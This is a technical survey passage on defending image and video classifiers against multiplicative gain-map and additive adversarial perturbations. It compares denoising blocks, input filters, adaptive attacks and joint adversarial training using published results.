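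Xie and colleagues added four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152 and trained it on ImageNet against 30-step PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/256. For comparison, they trained the same network without the blocks. The attacker could compute gradients through the blocks.

| PGD steps | Robust accuracy without blocks | With blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| 100 | 41.7% | 45.5% |
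| 2,000 | 39.2% | 42.6% |

The denoising blocks added three to four percentage points to accuracy under attack, so most of the robustness came from adversarial training. They also raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images from 62.32% to 65.30%. An entry based on the method won a 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers, while the runner-up scored 40.8%.

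Further experiments separated the effect of the filter from that of the extra layers around it. Against five black-box attacks, the network's accuracy was 43.1% without denoising blocks, 44.1% with blocks that contained only the 1×1 convolution, and 46.4% with non-local means. Blocks with mean, median or bilateral filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, about the same as blocks without a filter, but every kind of filter helped under white-box attacks. The 1×1 convolution was also essential, since removing it from the non-local blocks lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD to 36.8%, below the 41.7% of the network without blocks.

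The white-box figures probably overstate robustness, because each attack targeted one wrong class picked at random from 1,000. An attacker who accepts any wrong label has an easier task.

All of these attacks were additive. The limit of 16/256 covers every gain map at 1.04, but withstanding PGD doesn't prove that a network withstands every pattern within that limit. The ImageNet results are therefore only indirect evidence of resistance to multiplicative attacks.

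### The same blocks under multiplicative attacks

Lo and Patel tested Feature Denoising against gain maps, using their video classifier and the UCF101 clips. They inserted four non-local blocks, using either a 3D version that compares positions across the whole clip or a 2D version that treats each frame separately. They trained every network on either a multiplicative attack or its additive counterpart, and tested it on the multiplicative one. The table gives accuracy in percent under each of their five attacks.

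| Network | Trained on | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | Rectangle | Border | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocks | Clean clips | 7.19 | 2.67 | 2.30 | 0.26 | 4.02 |
| No blocks | Multiplicative | 47.00 | 16.23 | 44.12 | 66.35 | 55.54 |
| No blocks | Additive | 41.61 | 9.94 | 42.45 | 51.23 | 54.74 |
| 3D blocks | Multiplicative | 42.69 | 14.75 | 39.31 | 60.53 | 48.37 |
| 3D blocks | Additive | 31.46 | 9.15 | 37.72 | 48.98 | 48.06 |
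| 2D blocks | Multiplicative | 41.87 | 14.04 | 40.34 | 58.97 | 47.48 |
| 2D blocks | Additive | 30.16 | 10.23 | 39.65 | 47.82 | 47.18 |

In 19 of 20 comparisons, the network with denoising blocks was less accurate than the network trained the same way without them. The blocks lowered accuracy even without an attack. Networks trained and tested on clean clips scored 76.90% without blocks, 70.82% with 3D blocks and 69.47% with 2D blocks. On ImageNet, by contrast, Xie and colleagues found that adding the blocks changed the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-152 by only 0.17 points. Lo and Patel conclude that an excellent defence for images may not work for video.

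The results are too inconsistent to show that denoising has a particular weakness against multiplicative perturbations. The $\ell_\infty$ column hints at one. There, the 3D blocks lower accuracy by 10.2 points after additive training, as if they had learned to suppress added patterns and coped badly with gain maps. After multiplicative training they lower it by 4.3 points, less than on clean clips. But in each of the other four columns, both versions of the blocks lower accuracy more after multiplicative training than after additive training.

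Lo and Patel also report no additive attacks on these networks, so the experiment cannot show whether the problem is specific to multiplicative attacks. If the blocks had lowered accuracy just as much under additive attacks, the cause would be the blocks themselves or the video data.

A different denoising block, OUDefend, did better on video. In *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos*, Lo, Valanarasu and Patel (2020) point out that most restoration networks shrink their feature maps and then enlarge them, which captures the whole scene but overlooks local detail. OUDefend adds a second representation that preserves this detail, and they report that the block improved robustness to additive, multiplicative and physically realisable attacks. Denoising inside a network can therefore help against multiplicative attacks, at least on video and when the block is trained together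 with the rest of the network.

### Filters in front of a still-image classifier

*Feature Denoising* and OUDefend filter features, but a simpler defence filters the image before the classifier receives it. *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes an experiment of this kind on CIFAR-10, using both PGD and the still-image version of MultAV, each with an $\ell_\infty$ and an $\ell_2$ limit. It compares four standard defences with halftoning, which redraws an image using values that are fully on or fully off:

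- Gaussian blur with a 5 by 5 window and $\sigma = 1.5$
- non-local means
- JPEG compression at quality 30 out of 100
- reduction of each colour channel to one bit, so that every value becomes 0 or 1

The attacks are adaptive. For JPEG, bit reduction and halftoning, which have no useful gradient, the attacker substitutes an approximation.

Based on its settings, the blur should keep about 5% of a ripple that repeats every 4 pixels, 62% of one that repeats every 8, and 89% of one that repeats every 16. An adaptive attacker should therefore be able to get more of a perturbation through the blur by using coarser patterns, whether the perturbation is additive or multiplicative.

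Reducing each channel to one bit should make the two attacks almost equivalent. If the cut-off is 0.5, an attacker can change the result only by pushing a value across it. A ratio bound of 1.04 allows this for values between about 0.481 and 0.52, while an additive limit of 4/255 allows it for values between about 0.484 and 0.516. A gain map can change bright pixels more than an additive attack can, but this doesn't help the attacker because those pixels become 1 either way.

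There seems to be no published test of blur, non-local means or total variation against exposure and lightness attacks. Huang and colleagues leave defences against their lightness attack to future work. The nearest evidence comes from attacks that change colours or add clouds.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) presents an attack that recolours photographs, and tests it against JPEG compression at quality 75, feature squeezing (fewer colour levels and light smoothing) and adversarial training. The attack withstood JPEG compression and adversarial training, which the paper attributes to its large, spatially smooth changes. It was less resistant to the defences when the colours were more realistic. The attack's success against JPEG compression fits the argument that smooth changes pass through filters. However, recolouring is not a gain map with a ratio bound,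 and the size of the changes may matter as much as their smoothness.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, used an attack that is partly multiplicative. They blend a satellite or aerial image $x$ with synthetic cloud:

$$x' = x \odot (1 - M) + C \odot M,$$

where $M$ is the cloud's thickness at each pixel and $C$ is its colour. The first term is a gain map that dims the ground, and the second adds light. The thickest permitted cloud has $M = 0.65$, which leaves 35% of the ground's brightness, so this attack goes far beyond a ratio bound of 1.04. The attacker sees only the classifier's output probabilities and adjusts the shape and thickness of the cloud by trial and error, with up to 3,000 queries per image.

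Across eight networks, the clouds fooled the classifier on an average of 90.72% of images in one dataset and 94.73% in another. Ma and colleagues then applied two defences to the finished adversarial images from the first dataset. Total-variation minimisation, which reconstructs the image from a random selection of its pixels, worked well against the clouds and against two additive attacks. JPEG compression did little against an iterated gradient attack but removed more of the clouds' effect.

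The JPEG result is the reverse of what we would expect from smoothness alone. A likely reason is that the cloud search stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, which leaves the image just across the border between two classes, where almost any disturbance can push it back. The gradient attack takes all its steps even after the classifier makes a mistake, so its images can end up further past the border.

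Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that additive attacks that look for the smallest successful change are similarly fragile. They tried random noise, fewer colour levels and two kinds of compression as defences. At its best setting, each restored accuracy to roughly 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The amount a defence disturbed the image mattered much more than the type of disturbance. A filter that corrects the labels of barely misclassified images may therefore do so without identifying and removing the attacker's pattern.

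### Why adaptive attacks decide these tests

Ma and colleagues filtered images from an oblivious attack, meaning the attacker didn't know about the filter. This kind of test is especially misleading for gain maps, because an attack that chooses each factor separately usually produces fine grain, which a filter easily disrupts.

An adaptive attacker computes the gradient through the filter as well. If the filter has no usable gradient, a common substitute is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA):

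1. Run the image through the real defence and the classifier, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the filtered image.
3. Pretend that the defence returned its input unchanged, and use that gradient to update the original image. For a gain map, update the factors instead of adding a pattern.
4. Repeat, running the real defence again each time.

The approximation affects only the direction of each step. The attacker still checks the result against the real defence.

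Adaptive attacks can reduce a defended classifier's accuracy much more than oblivious ones. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested a defence that discards half of an image's frequency content. The defended CIFAR-10 classifier kept up to 50% accuracy under an oblivious attack with an $\ell_2$ size of 0.4, but its accuracy fell to 0% under an adaptive attack.

Keeping the filter secret helps only a little, because an attacker can prepare for disturbances in general without knowing which one the defender uses. In another experiment, Dziedzic and Krishnan let the attacker assume the defence added random noise from a Laplace distribution, and allowed one adaptive step. The resulting images reduced accuracy to 3.05% under frequency compression and to 23.35% under a defence that used fewer colour levels.

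Median filters fail in a similar way. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) put a median filter inside the attacked model and computed new adversarial examples for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the average perturbation was no larger than the 1.38 needed without a filter, and wider filters didn't make the attack any harder.

The best-known example involves two denoisers from a 2018 conference. Pixel Deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image. The High-level representation Guided Denoiser (HGD) is the trained network that stopped most ordinary attacks in the oblivious test by Dabouei and colleagues. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini attacked both on ImageNet with an additive limit of 4/255, which was tighter than in the original evaluations. They used BPDA for the pixel replacement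 and ordinary PGD for HGD, which has a usable gradient. Both defended classifiers fell to 0% accuracy.

The attacks could even make the classifier give a wrong label of the attacker's choice, succeeding on 97% of images against Pixel Deflection and 100% against HGD. HGD's developers acknowledged that they had considered only oblivious attackers, who don't know a defence is in place. Athalye and Carlini reply that any serious attacker would consider that possibility, so security against oblivious attacks has no practical use.

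These successful attacks used additive patterns, but some of them also work as gain maps. If every pixel of an image is brighter than about 0.41, a ratio bound of 1.04 permits every valid change that an additive limit of 4/255 permits. Both denoisers would therefore also fail against gain maps on such images. On darker images, the ratio bound allows smaller changes at some pixels, so the additive result doesn't show whether the denoisers would fail.

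### Noise and bilateral filters built into the network

Dziedzic and Krishnan found that defences which disturb the input offer almost no protection against adaptive attacks unless the classifier is trained with the same disturbances. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) follow that principle in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*. Their defence adds random noise to each image and then applies a bilateral filter many times, both in training and in use. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.18 on the 0 to 1 scale, several times larger than any change the usual attack limits allow.

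They first tested the filter and the noise separately and together on CIFAR-10, using a small network without adversarial training. Under an additive $\ell_\infty$ attack at about 8/255, accuracy was 0.2% without a defence, 1.0% with the filter, 25.5% with noise, and 36.5% with both. But noise can also make the attacker's gradient misleading. Expectation over transformation (EoT) reduces this by averaging the gradient over several random draws. Under an EoT attack, the accuracies were 0.2%, 1.2%, 12.0% and 18.9%, in the same order. The filter was therefore nearly useless alone but improved accuracy when combined with noise.

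The result was different on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. At about 4/255, accuracy was 27.0% with the filter alone, 38.2% with noise alone and 37.9% with both, so adding the filter to the noise did not improve accuracy.

Stalder and colleagues then combined the defence with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack and under its EoT version, which is the fairer test of a randomised defence. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the two numbers after it describe the network's depth and width.

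| Network | Without noise and filter | With both, AutoAttack | With both, EoT AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 400 epochs | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12, 3,000 epochs | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The improvement shrinks under EoT, from 8.96 to 4.08 points for the smallest network and from 2.91 to 1.59 for the largest. The comparison for the largest network is less exact, because the score without the defence comes from earlier work that used three times as much synthetic training data. Stalder and colleagues say their best network beats the previous best comparable model, which scored 73.71%, but this holds only under standard AutoAttack. Under EoT, their network scores slightly lower than that model, although training it took about 35% as much computation.

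They also designed an attack, TABPDA, against their own defence. It skips the noise and uses the filtered image to approximate the defence's average output. The defence still improved accuracy under this attack, but it lost its especially large advantage at higher attack limits. They suggest part of that advantage came from gradient masking, where a defence hides useful gradients without removing the vulnerability.

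A stronger attack could reduce the remaining gains. TABPDA's approximation of the average would be exact if the filter were linear, but a bilateral filter's weights depend on the pixel values, so averaging before the filter isn't the same as averaging after it. TABPDA also ran for at most ten rounds, and the separate EoT attack averaged only two random draws per step.

All of these tests used additive attacks. Robustness at 8/255 covers gain maps only up to a ratio bound of about 1.032, and nobody seems to have tested this defence with larger ones. The defence's theory is also a poor guide to smooth gain maps. Stalder and colleagues model an ideal filter that leaves natural images unchanged and shrinks any departure from them. Such a filter would not alter a slightly relit photograph, so any protection against relighting would have to come from the classifier.

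### What a fair comparison needs

To show that a denoiser works less well against multiplicative attacks than additive ones, an experiment must measure accuracy with and without the denoiser under each kind of attack. Lo and Patel measured both accuracies only under multiplicative attacks. The tester should first choose $c$ and $\varepsilon$ so that the classifier without the denoiser is equally accurate under both attacks. Suppose this accuracy is 40%. If adding the denoiser raises it to 55% under the additive attack but only 43% under the multiplicative one, the denoiser is less effective against the multiplicative attack. Repeating the test at several strengths would show whether the difference depends on the chosen limits. Tests of denoising blocks inside a network also need a control with the same extra layers but no filter, like the one Xie and colleagues used.

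Both attacks need enough steps to test a defence properly. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the network with denoising blocks lost ten points of accuracy when PGD went from 10 to 100 steps, and nearly three more by 2,000. Lo and Patel attacked their defended networks with only five steps, so accuracy under a longer attack could be much lower. Testers should keep adding steps and random starting points until accuracy stops falling.

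An attack must take gradients through the whole defence, using BPDA for steps that have no useful gradient and EoT for random ones. Some simple checks can reveal a failed attack. Dziedzic and Krishnan suggest comparing white-box and black-box attacks, because an attacker who knows the whole defence shouldn't do worse than one who sees only its outputs. Another check is to set a very large perturbation limit. With a ratio bound of 1,000, an attacker can make any image practically black, so no classifier should beat a constant guess, which scores 10% on a balanced set of ten classes. A higher score would mean that the attack had missed perturbations known to exist.

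Finally, the tester should record which images survive both attacks, using the same network and filter settings throughout. Otherwise a defender could report results with one filter strength for additive attacks and another for gain maps, although in a deployed system the strength has to be set before the attack is known. Xie and colleagues used a similarly strict count in a black-box test, where an image was correct only if the classifier withstood every attack on it. HGD, the previous year's competition winner, scored 13.4% against three attackers and 0.04% when two more were added.

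## Can a classifier be trained to resist both kinds of attack?

Adversarial training can probably produce a classifier that resists both additive attacks and gain maps. Nobody seems to have published one for still images, so the evidence comes from other pairs of attacks. A network trained on two kinds of attack withstands an attacker who can choose between them much better than a network trained on one. However, it is usually 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate on each attack than a network trained on that attack alone.

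### Training on one attack or several

For a given training image, let $L_+$ be the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the additive limit $\varepsilon$, and $L_\times$ the highest within the ratio bound $c$. Adversarial training on one attack minimises the average of $L_+$ or of $L_\times$. Tramèr and Boneh introduced two ways of training on several attacks, which for this pair become

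$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(L_+, L_\times)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{2}(L_+ + L_\times)\big].$$

Both strategies run both attacks on every training image. The max strategy then updates the network only on the attacked image with the higher loss, while the average strategy uses both. Suppose an image has a loss of 0.3 under the additive attack and 2.0 under the gain map. An update that lowers the first loss by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.1 reduces the average loss, but it helps an attacker who can choose between the two attacks. The max strategy would update the network to reduce only the second loss.

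Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, proposed a third option, multi steepest descent (MSD). To build a single perturbation, it tries one step of each attack in every round and keeps the step that raises the loss most.

### Why robustness may not carry over

A classifier can resist one attack by relying on features that the attack hardly changes, but a different attack may easily change those features. For example, consider a two-pixel image under additive attacks at 4/255 and gain maps at 1.04. Suppose the dark pixel is 0.02 in class A and 0.04 in class B, and the bright pixel is 0.80 in A and 0.85 in B.

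A classifier that checks whether the dark pixel exceeds 0.03 withstands every gain map, which can raise the pixel from 0.02 to at most 0.0208, but not an additive attack, which can raise it to 0.036. A classifier that checks whether the bright pixel exceeds 0.825 withstands an additive attack, which can raise the pixel from 0.80 to at most 0.816, but not a gain map, which can raise it to 0.832. In this case, a classifier that checks whether the sum of the two pixels exceeds 0.854 withstands either attack, though not both at full strength on the same image.

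For some pairs of attacks, no classifier can achieve a compromise between resisting one and resisting the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for a simple artificial task with two equally likely labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features equals $y\eta$, where $\eta$ is small, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

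As an illustration, take $p_0 = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$:

- A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate. An $\ell_\infty$ attack that changes every feature by up to 0.06 can't flip it. An $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the sum of all the changes, needs a total of only 2 to turn $+1$ into $-1$, and so reduces accuracy to 0%.
- A classifier that adds up the weak features is 99.9% accurate. An $\ell_1$ attack of size 2 barely moves a sum that averages 300 in one class and −300 in the other. The $\ell_\infty$ attack shifts the sum by 600 and leaves 0.1% accuracy.

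Their theorem covers every classifier, including those that combine the features. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $2\eta$ and an $\ell_1$ limit of 2, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is the accuracy of always guessing the same label. They proved a similar, slightly weaker result for $\ell_\infty$ attacks paired with small rotations and shifts.

Resisting additive attacks should conflict much less with resisting gain maps at the usual settings. A gain map at 1.04 changes each pixel value by at most about 9.8/255, and existing networks keep about 75% accuracy under additive attacks of up to 8/255. In the MultAV experiments on video, additive training gave most of the resistance to $\ell_\infty$ gain maps that multiplicative training gave.

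### How large the trade-off is

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh paired an $\ell_\infty$ attack at 4/255 with either an $\ell_1$ attack of size 2000/255 or rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table gives accuracy against an attacker who can choose between the two attacks for each image. The last row is the highest accuracy possible for a network that does as well on each attack as the network trained against that attack alone.

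| Training | $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, average strategy | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, max strategy | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Limit without a trade-off | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Joint training therefore came within about five points of the limit. The max strategy scored slightly higher than the average strategy, but with only 1,000 test images, the difference could be due to chance. Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images, so the shortfall came from poor generalisation. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that such networks may memorise more because they can't find features that resist both attacks.

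The results on MNIST were worse. A network trained on $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks seemed robust to gradient attacks, but its accuracy was only about 50% once the tests included attacks that don't use gradients. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixels below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the gradient at those pixels was zero and didn't show gradient attacks that raising a pixel above the threshold would change the prediction.

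### Results from 2025 and 2026

Progress since 2019 has been slow. *S2O* (2026) reports the highest accuracy among the methods it compares on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can choose between $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. It builds on *RAMP* (2024), which encourages similar outputs under different attacks, and adds a penalty on correlations between the network's weights.

With limits of 2/255, 0.5 and 12 for the three attacks, the combined method reached 59.9%, *RAMP* alone 59.1%, and Tramèr and Boneh's approach 56.4%. With the first two limits raised to 8/255 and 1.5, the scores were 37.5%, 37.1% and 35.6%, in the same order. All the networks were ResNet-18s, which are small, so larger ones might score higher.

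These scores nearly equal each network's accuracy on its hardest single attack. At the smaller limits, the combined method scored 59.9% against the $\ell_1$ attack alone, so nearly all the images classified correctly under this attack were also classified correctly under the other two. Adding a gain map would therefore lower the score only slightly, unless it was the hardest attack or fooled the network on different images.

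Papers define "union" accuracy differently, so comparing their results needs care. *Generalist++* (2025) uses the term for the average of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ accuracy, which can be much higher than accuracy against an attacker who can choose between the two attacks.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) also measures accuracy on attacks left out of training. It trains networks on $\ell_\infty$ patterns and StAdv, an attack that slightly warps the image, and then tests them on two more attacks, $\ell_2$ patterns and recolouring. The table gives accuracy in percent.

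| Training | $\ell_\infty$ | Warping | Recolouring (left out) | $\ell_2$ (left out) | Worst of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 51.44 | 14.87 | 62.48 | 59.48 | 11.90 |
| Both, average strategy | 30.05 | 54.40 | 46.71 | 52.10 | 26.75 |
| Both, max strategy | 44.96 | 53.68 | 64.24 | 60.85 | 39.81 |

The choice of strategy mattered much more here. Compared with $\ell_\infty$ training alone, the average strategy lowered accuracy against recolouring by almost 16 points, while the max strategy raised it slightly. Recolouring is the closest of these attacks to a gain map, but it has no ratio bound. None of these recent comparisons includes a ratio-bounded multiplicative attack.

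### Training with masks

In *Learning with Multiplicative Perturbations*, Yang and Ji did train on multiplication, using masks that multiply each input value by 0 or 1. Their method xAT chooses the mask that most increases the loss on the correct label. A second version, xVAT, instead chooses the mask that most changes the network's own prediction, so it also works on unlabelled images. For a mask $z$, both maximise

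$$D(z) + \lambda \|z\|_0,$$

where $D(z)$ measures the damage to the prediction and $\|z\|_0$ counts the values that the mask keeps. Without the second term, the best mask would usually erase the whole image.

A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so Yang and Ji replaced it with a random value from a "hard concrete" distribution:

1. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and compute $s = \sigma\big((\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha)/\beta\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\beta = 2/3$, and $\alpha$ is learned.
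2. Stretch $s$ from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.1 to 1.1.
3. Set negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

The stretching makes exact zeros and ones common, while the values in between provide a gradient for $\alpha$. When $\log\alpha = 0$, the result is 0 in about 17% of draws, 1 in another 17%, and a fraction in the rest. A tiny network with one 3 by 3 filter can predict $\alpha$ for each image. This made xVAT train about 30% faster than VAT, its additive counterpart, on every dataset except MNIST.

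The table gives accuracy on unattacked images, in percent, after training with all the labels. Additive adversarial training here uses an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.89 | 93.24 | 73.58 |
| Additive adversarial training | 99.21 | 93.90 | 74.04 |
| VAT | 99.36 | 94.19 | 75.02 |
| xAT | 99.18 | 93.70 | 74.62 |
| xVAT | 99.08 | 93.88 | 75.30 |

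Masks helped more when labels were scarce. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, xVAT scored 86.59% and VAT scored 85.18%. With 10,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images, xVAT scored 61.76% and VAT scored 59.71%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the two methods scored nearly the same.

Yang and Ji describe the result as more robust training, but they report no accuracy under attack. Most of their masks were also not gain maps on brightness. They shifted MNIST pixels to the range −0.5 to 0.5 to let the mask affect the black background, so multiplying by 0 turns a black pixel grey. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they applied the mask after a transformation that removes correlations between pixels. Even a true blackout mask goes far beyond any ratio bound, and training against large changes to a few pixels may not help against small changes to all of them.

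### Separate normalisation for each attack

Training against one attack can transfer badly to another. In *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, Lo and Patel (2020) trained a video classifier on a rectangle attack, which can change the pixels in a 30 by 30 rectangle by any amount. The classifier scored 69.0% against that attack but only 12.5% against PGD at 4/255.

They attribute part of the difficulty of joint training to batch normalisation, which rescales features using their average and spread in the training data. Each kind of attack shifts these statistics differently, so a single set fits none of them well. Their defence, MultiBN, has three branches with separate statistics for clean videos, norm-bounded attacks and physically realisable attacks such as the rectangle. A second network estimates the type of input and weights the branches accordingly. The rest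 of the classifier is shared.

Lo and Patel trained MultiBN on clean clips and on clips attacked with PGD or the rectangle attack. They also tested it on a border attack and an attack on 100 scattered pixels per frame. The table gives accuracy on UCF101 in percent. The last column counts a clip only if the network classifies it correctly when clean and under all four attacks.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Border (left out) | Scattered pixels (left out) | All |
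|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 78.6 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 67.1 | 0.3 |
| Rectangle only | 82.6 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| Average strategy | 68.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 18.5 | 49.6 | 17.3 |
| Max strategy | 72.8 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 5.8 | 49.4 | 5.5 |
| MSD | 70.2 | 43.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 56.0 | 0.7 |
| MultiBN | 74.2 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 34.8 |

MultiBN also scored highest on CIFAR-10 images, with 36.9% in the last column, compared with 33.7% for the max strategy and 28.1% for the average strategy. Its advantage was smaller on HMDB51, a harder set of videos, where it scored 5.0% and the average strategy scored 1.4%.

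The defence depends on choosing the right branch, since the branch for norm-bounded attacks scored only 7.7% against rectangles. Lo and Patel therefore tested an attack designed to also mislead the network that chooses the branch. It did less damage than the ordinary attack, which is encouraging. But the attacks used five steps by default, and the branch weights include random noise that a stronger attack would average over.

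All four attacks are additive, including the rectangle and the border, where the attacker can add any amount. MultiBN might send gain maps to the branch for norm-bounded attacks, since gain maps and norm-bounded attacks both make small changes across the whole image, but this is untested. The OUDefend experiments included a multiplicative attack, but Lo and colleagues apparently trained against each attack separately.

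### Scaling the weights instead of the image

Training on gain maps might not even require changing the images. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, start from the fact that a neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Changing the input $x$ by $d$ therefore has the same effect on the neuron as multiplying its weights $w$ by suitable factors $\xi$:

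$$w \cdot (x + d) = (w \odot \xi) \cdot x, \qquad \xi_i = 1 + \frac{d_i}{x_i}.$$

The factors $\xi$ that reproduce an additive pattern by multiplication depend on the image, and no factor can brighten a black pixel. For a gain map, $\xi$ is the map itself, whatever the image.

This exact match holds only if the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. Most image networks start with convolutions, which apply the same few weights at every position. Scaling those weights can reproduce a uniform dimming of the image, but not a perturbation that multiplies each pixel by a different factor.

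The training method DAMP multiplies every weight in every layer by a random factor with mean 1, using new factors for different parts of each batch. It takes about as long as ordinary training. A theorem shows that the loss on corrupted images is at most the loss on clean images under some scaling of the weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. The proof covers only simple feedforward networks and does not establish whether random factors prepare a network for the particular scaling that corresponds to an attacker's image.

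Trinh and colleagues mainly tested natural corruptions such as noise, blur and changes of brightness. On ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs, a ResNet50 trained with DAMP had an error rate of 58.6%, compared with 61.7% for Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. On clean images, the error rates were almost equal, at 23.8% and 23.6% respectively. Adding random noise to the weights, instead of multiplying the weights by it, improved only slightly on ordinary training.

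The same ResNet50 remained very vulnerable to attack. The fast gradient sign method, with a small additive limit of 2/224, produced an error rate of 88.3% with DAMP and 90.7% with Dropout. That attack takes only one step, so PGD, which takes several, would probably remove most of the remaining accuracy. ASAM, which approximately chooses the worst weight factors instead of random ones, doubled the training time and gave an error rate of 89.7%.

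### What a joint training run would need

Joint training on additive attacks and gain maps needs limits set so that each attack is sometimes stronger. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, gain maps with a ratio bound below about 1.032 would add nothing, because the additive attack can already make the same changes. With a much larger bound, the max strategy would train almost entirely on gain maps. Counting how often each attack produces the higher loss, separately for dark and bright images, can reveal either problem.

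Running two ten-step attacks and one update takes about 21 gradient computations per batch, compared with 11 for a single attack. There are cheaper options. Both attacks follow the sign of the same gradient, so MSD could share one gradient between them at each step. The trainer could also run a single PGD attack that lets each pixel move as far as the looser of the two limits allows:

$$\min\left(x_i - \varepsilon,\ \frac{x_i}{c}\right) \le x'_i \le \max(x_i + \varepsilon,\ c\,x_i).$$

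With an additive limit of 4/255 and a ratio bound of 1.04, the additive limit applies to pixels below about 0.4 and the ratio bound to brighter ones. The resulting range includes every image that either attacker can reach and some that neither can. In the earlier three-pixel example, an attack using this range would shift the two classifiers' scores by 0.084 and 0.135, compared with 0.071 and 0.129 for the stronger single attack, so the extra difficulty is modest.

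Fine-tuning an existing network could save time too. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, training from scratch with the max strategy took about three times as long as $\ell_\infty$ training alone. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on both attacks added about half the original training time, and the resulting network scored slightly higher against all four attacks, at 40.96%.

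A fair test would compare the jointly trained network with networks trained on each attack alone, and with one trained on additive patterns up to a limit of about 10/255, which covers both attacks. If the last network matches the joint network's clean and robust accuracy, training on gain maps has no clear benefit.

Because of the gradient masking on MNIST, the tests should also include attacks that don't use gradients. They should include attacks left out of training too, such as relighting and lightness curves. Another useful test applies an additive pattern and a gain map to the same image. When Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker mix $\ell_\infty$ patterns with rotations and shifts under a shared budget, the accuracy of their max-trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, although it had trained on both kinds of attack.

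## Can a defence estimate the perturbation and undo it?

A defence with a good model of how the attacker changed the image can sometimes estimate the perturbation well enough to undo it. NAPPure (Nan and colleagues) searches for a clean image and a perturbation that would together produce the attacked image. In its developers' tests, it withstood blur, occlusion and distortion much better than ordinary purification. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on gain maps. Smooth gain maps would be the hardest case, because a slight change in lighting and a change in the scene itself can produce the same image.

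### Filtering the logarithm of the image

The simplest defence takes the natural logarithm of every pixel, denoises the resulting image and exponentiates the output. If the perturbation can multiply or divide each pixel by at most 1.04, it can change each logarithm by at most 0.039 in either direction, regardless of the pixel's brightness.

Working in the log domain lets non-local means use one strength setting for the whole image. With $h = 0.1$, two identical flat patches whose pixels are each randomly multiplied by 1.04 or 1/1.04 get a weight of about 0.73 at any brightness. Clean patches at 0.08 and 0.12 get almost no weight, as do clean patches at 0.5 and 0.7. The filter still loses faint contrast in bright areas, since clean patches at 0.85 and 0.90 get a weight of 0.72.

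Taking logarithms doesn't help with smooth gain maps, because a slow ripple in the factors remains a slow ripple in their logarithms, and a mild blur still leaves it almost unchanged. Repeating patterns also partly survive. If alternate columns have factors of 1.04 and 0.96, non-local means with $h = 0.1$ keeps about 35% of the pattern's contrast at every brightness.

A black pixel has value zero, which has no logarithm. A defender can first add a small offset $\delta$ to every pixel, but this shrinks a factor's effect on the logarithm at a pixel of value $x$ to about $x/(x+\delta)$ of its usual size. Rounding also changes the logarithm more at dark pixels. A step from 1 to 2 on the 0 to 255 scale changes it by 0.69, while a step from 200 to 201 changes it by 0.005.

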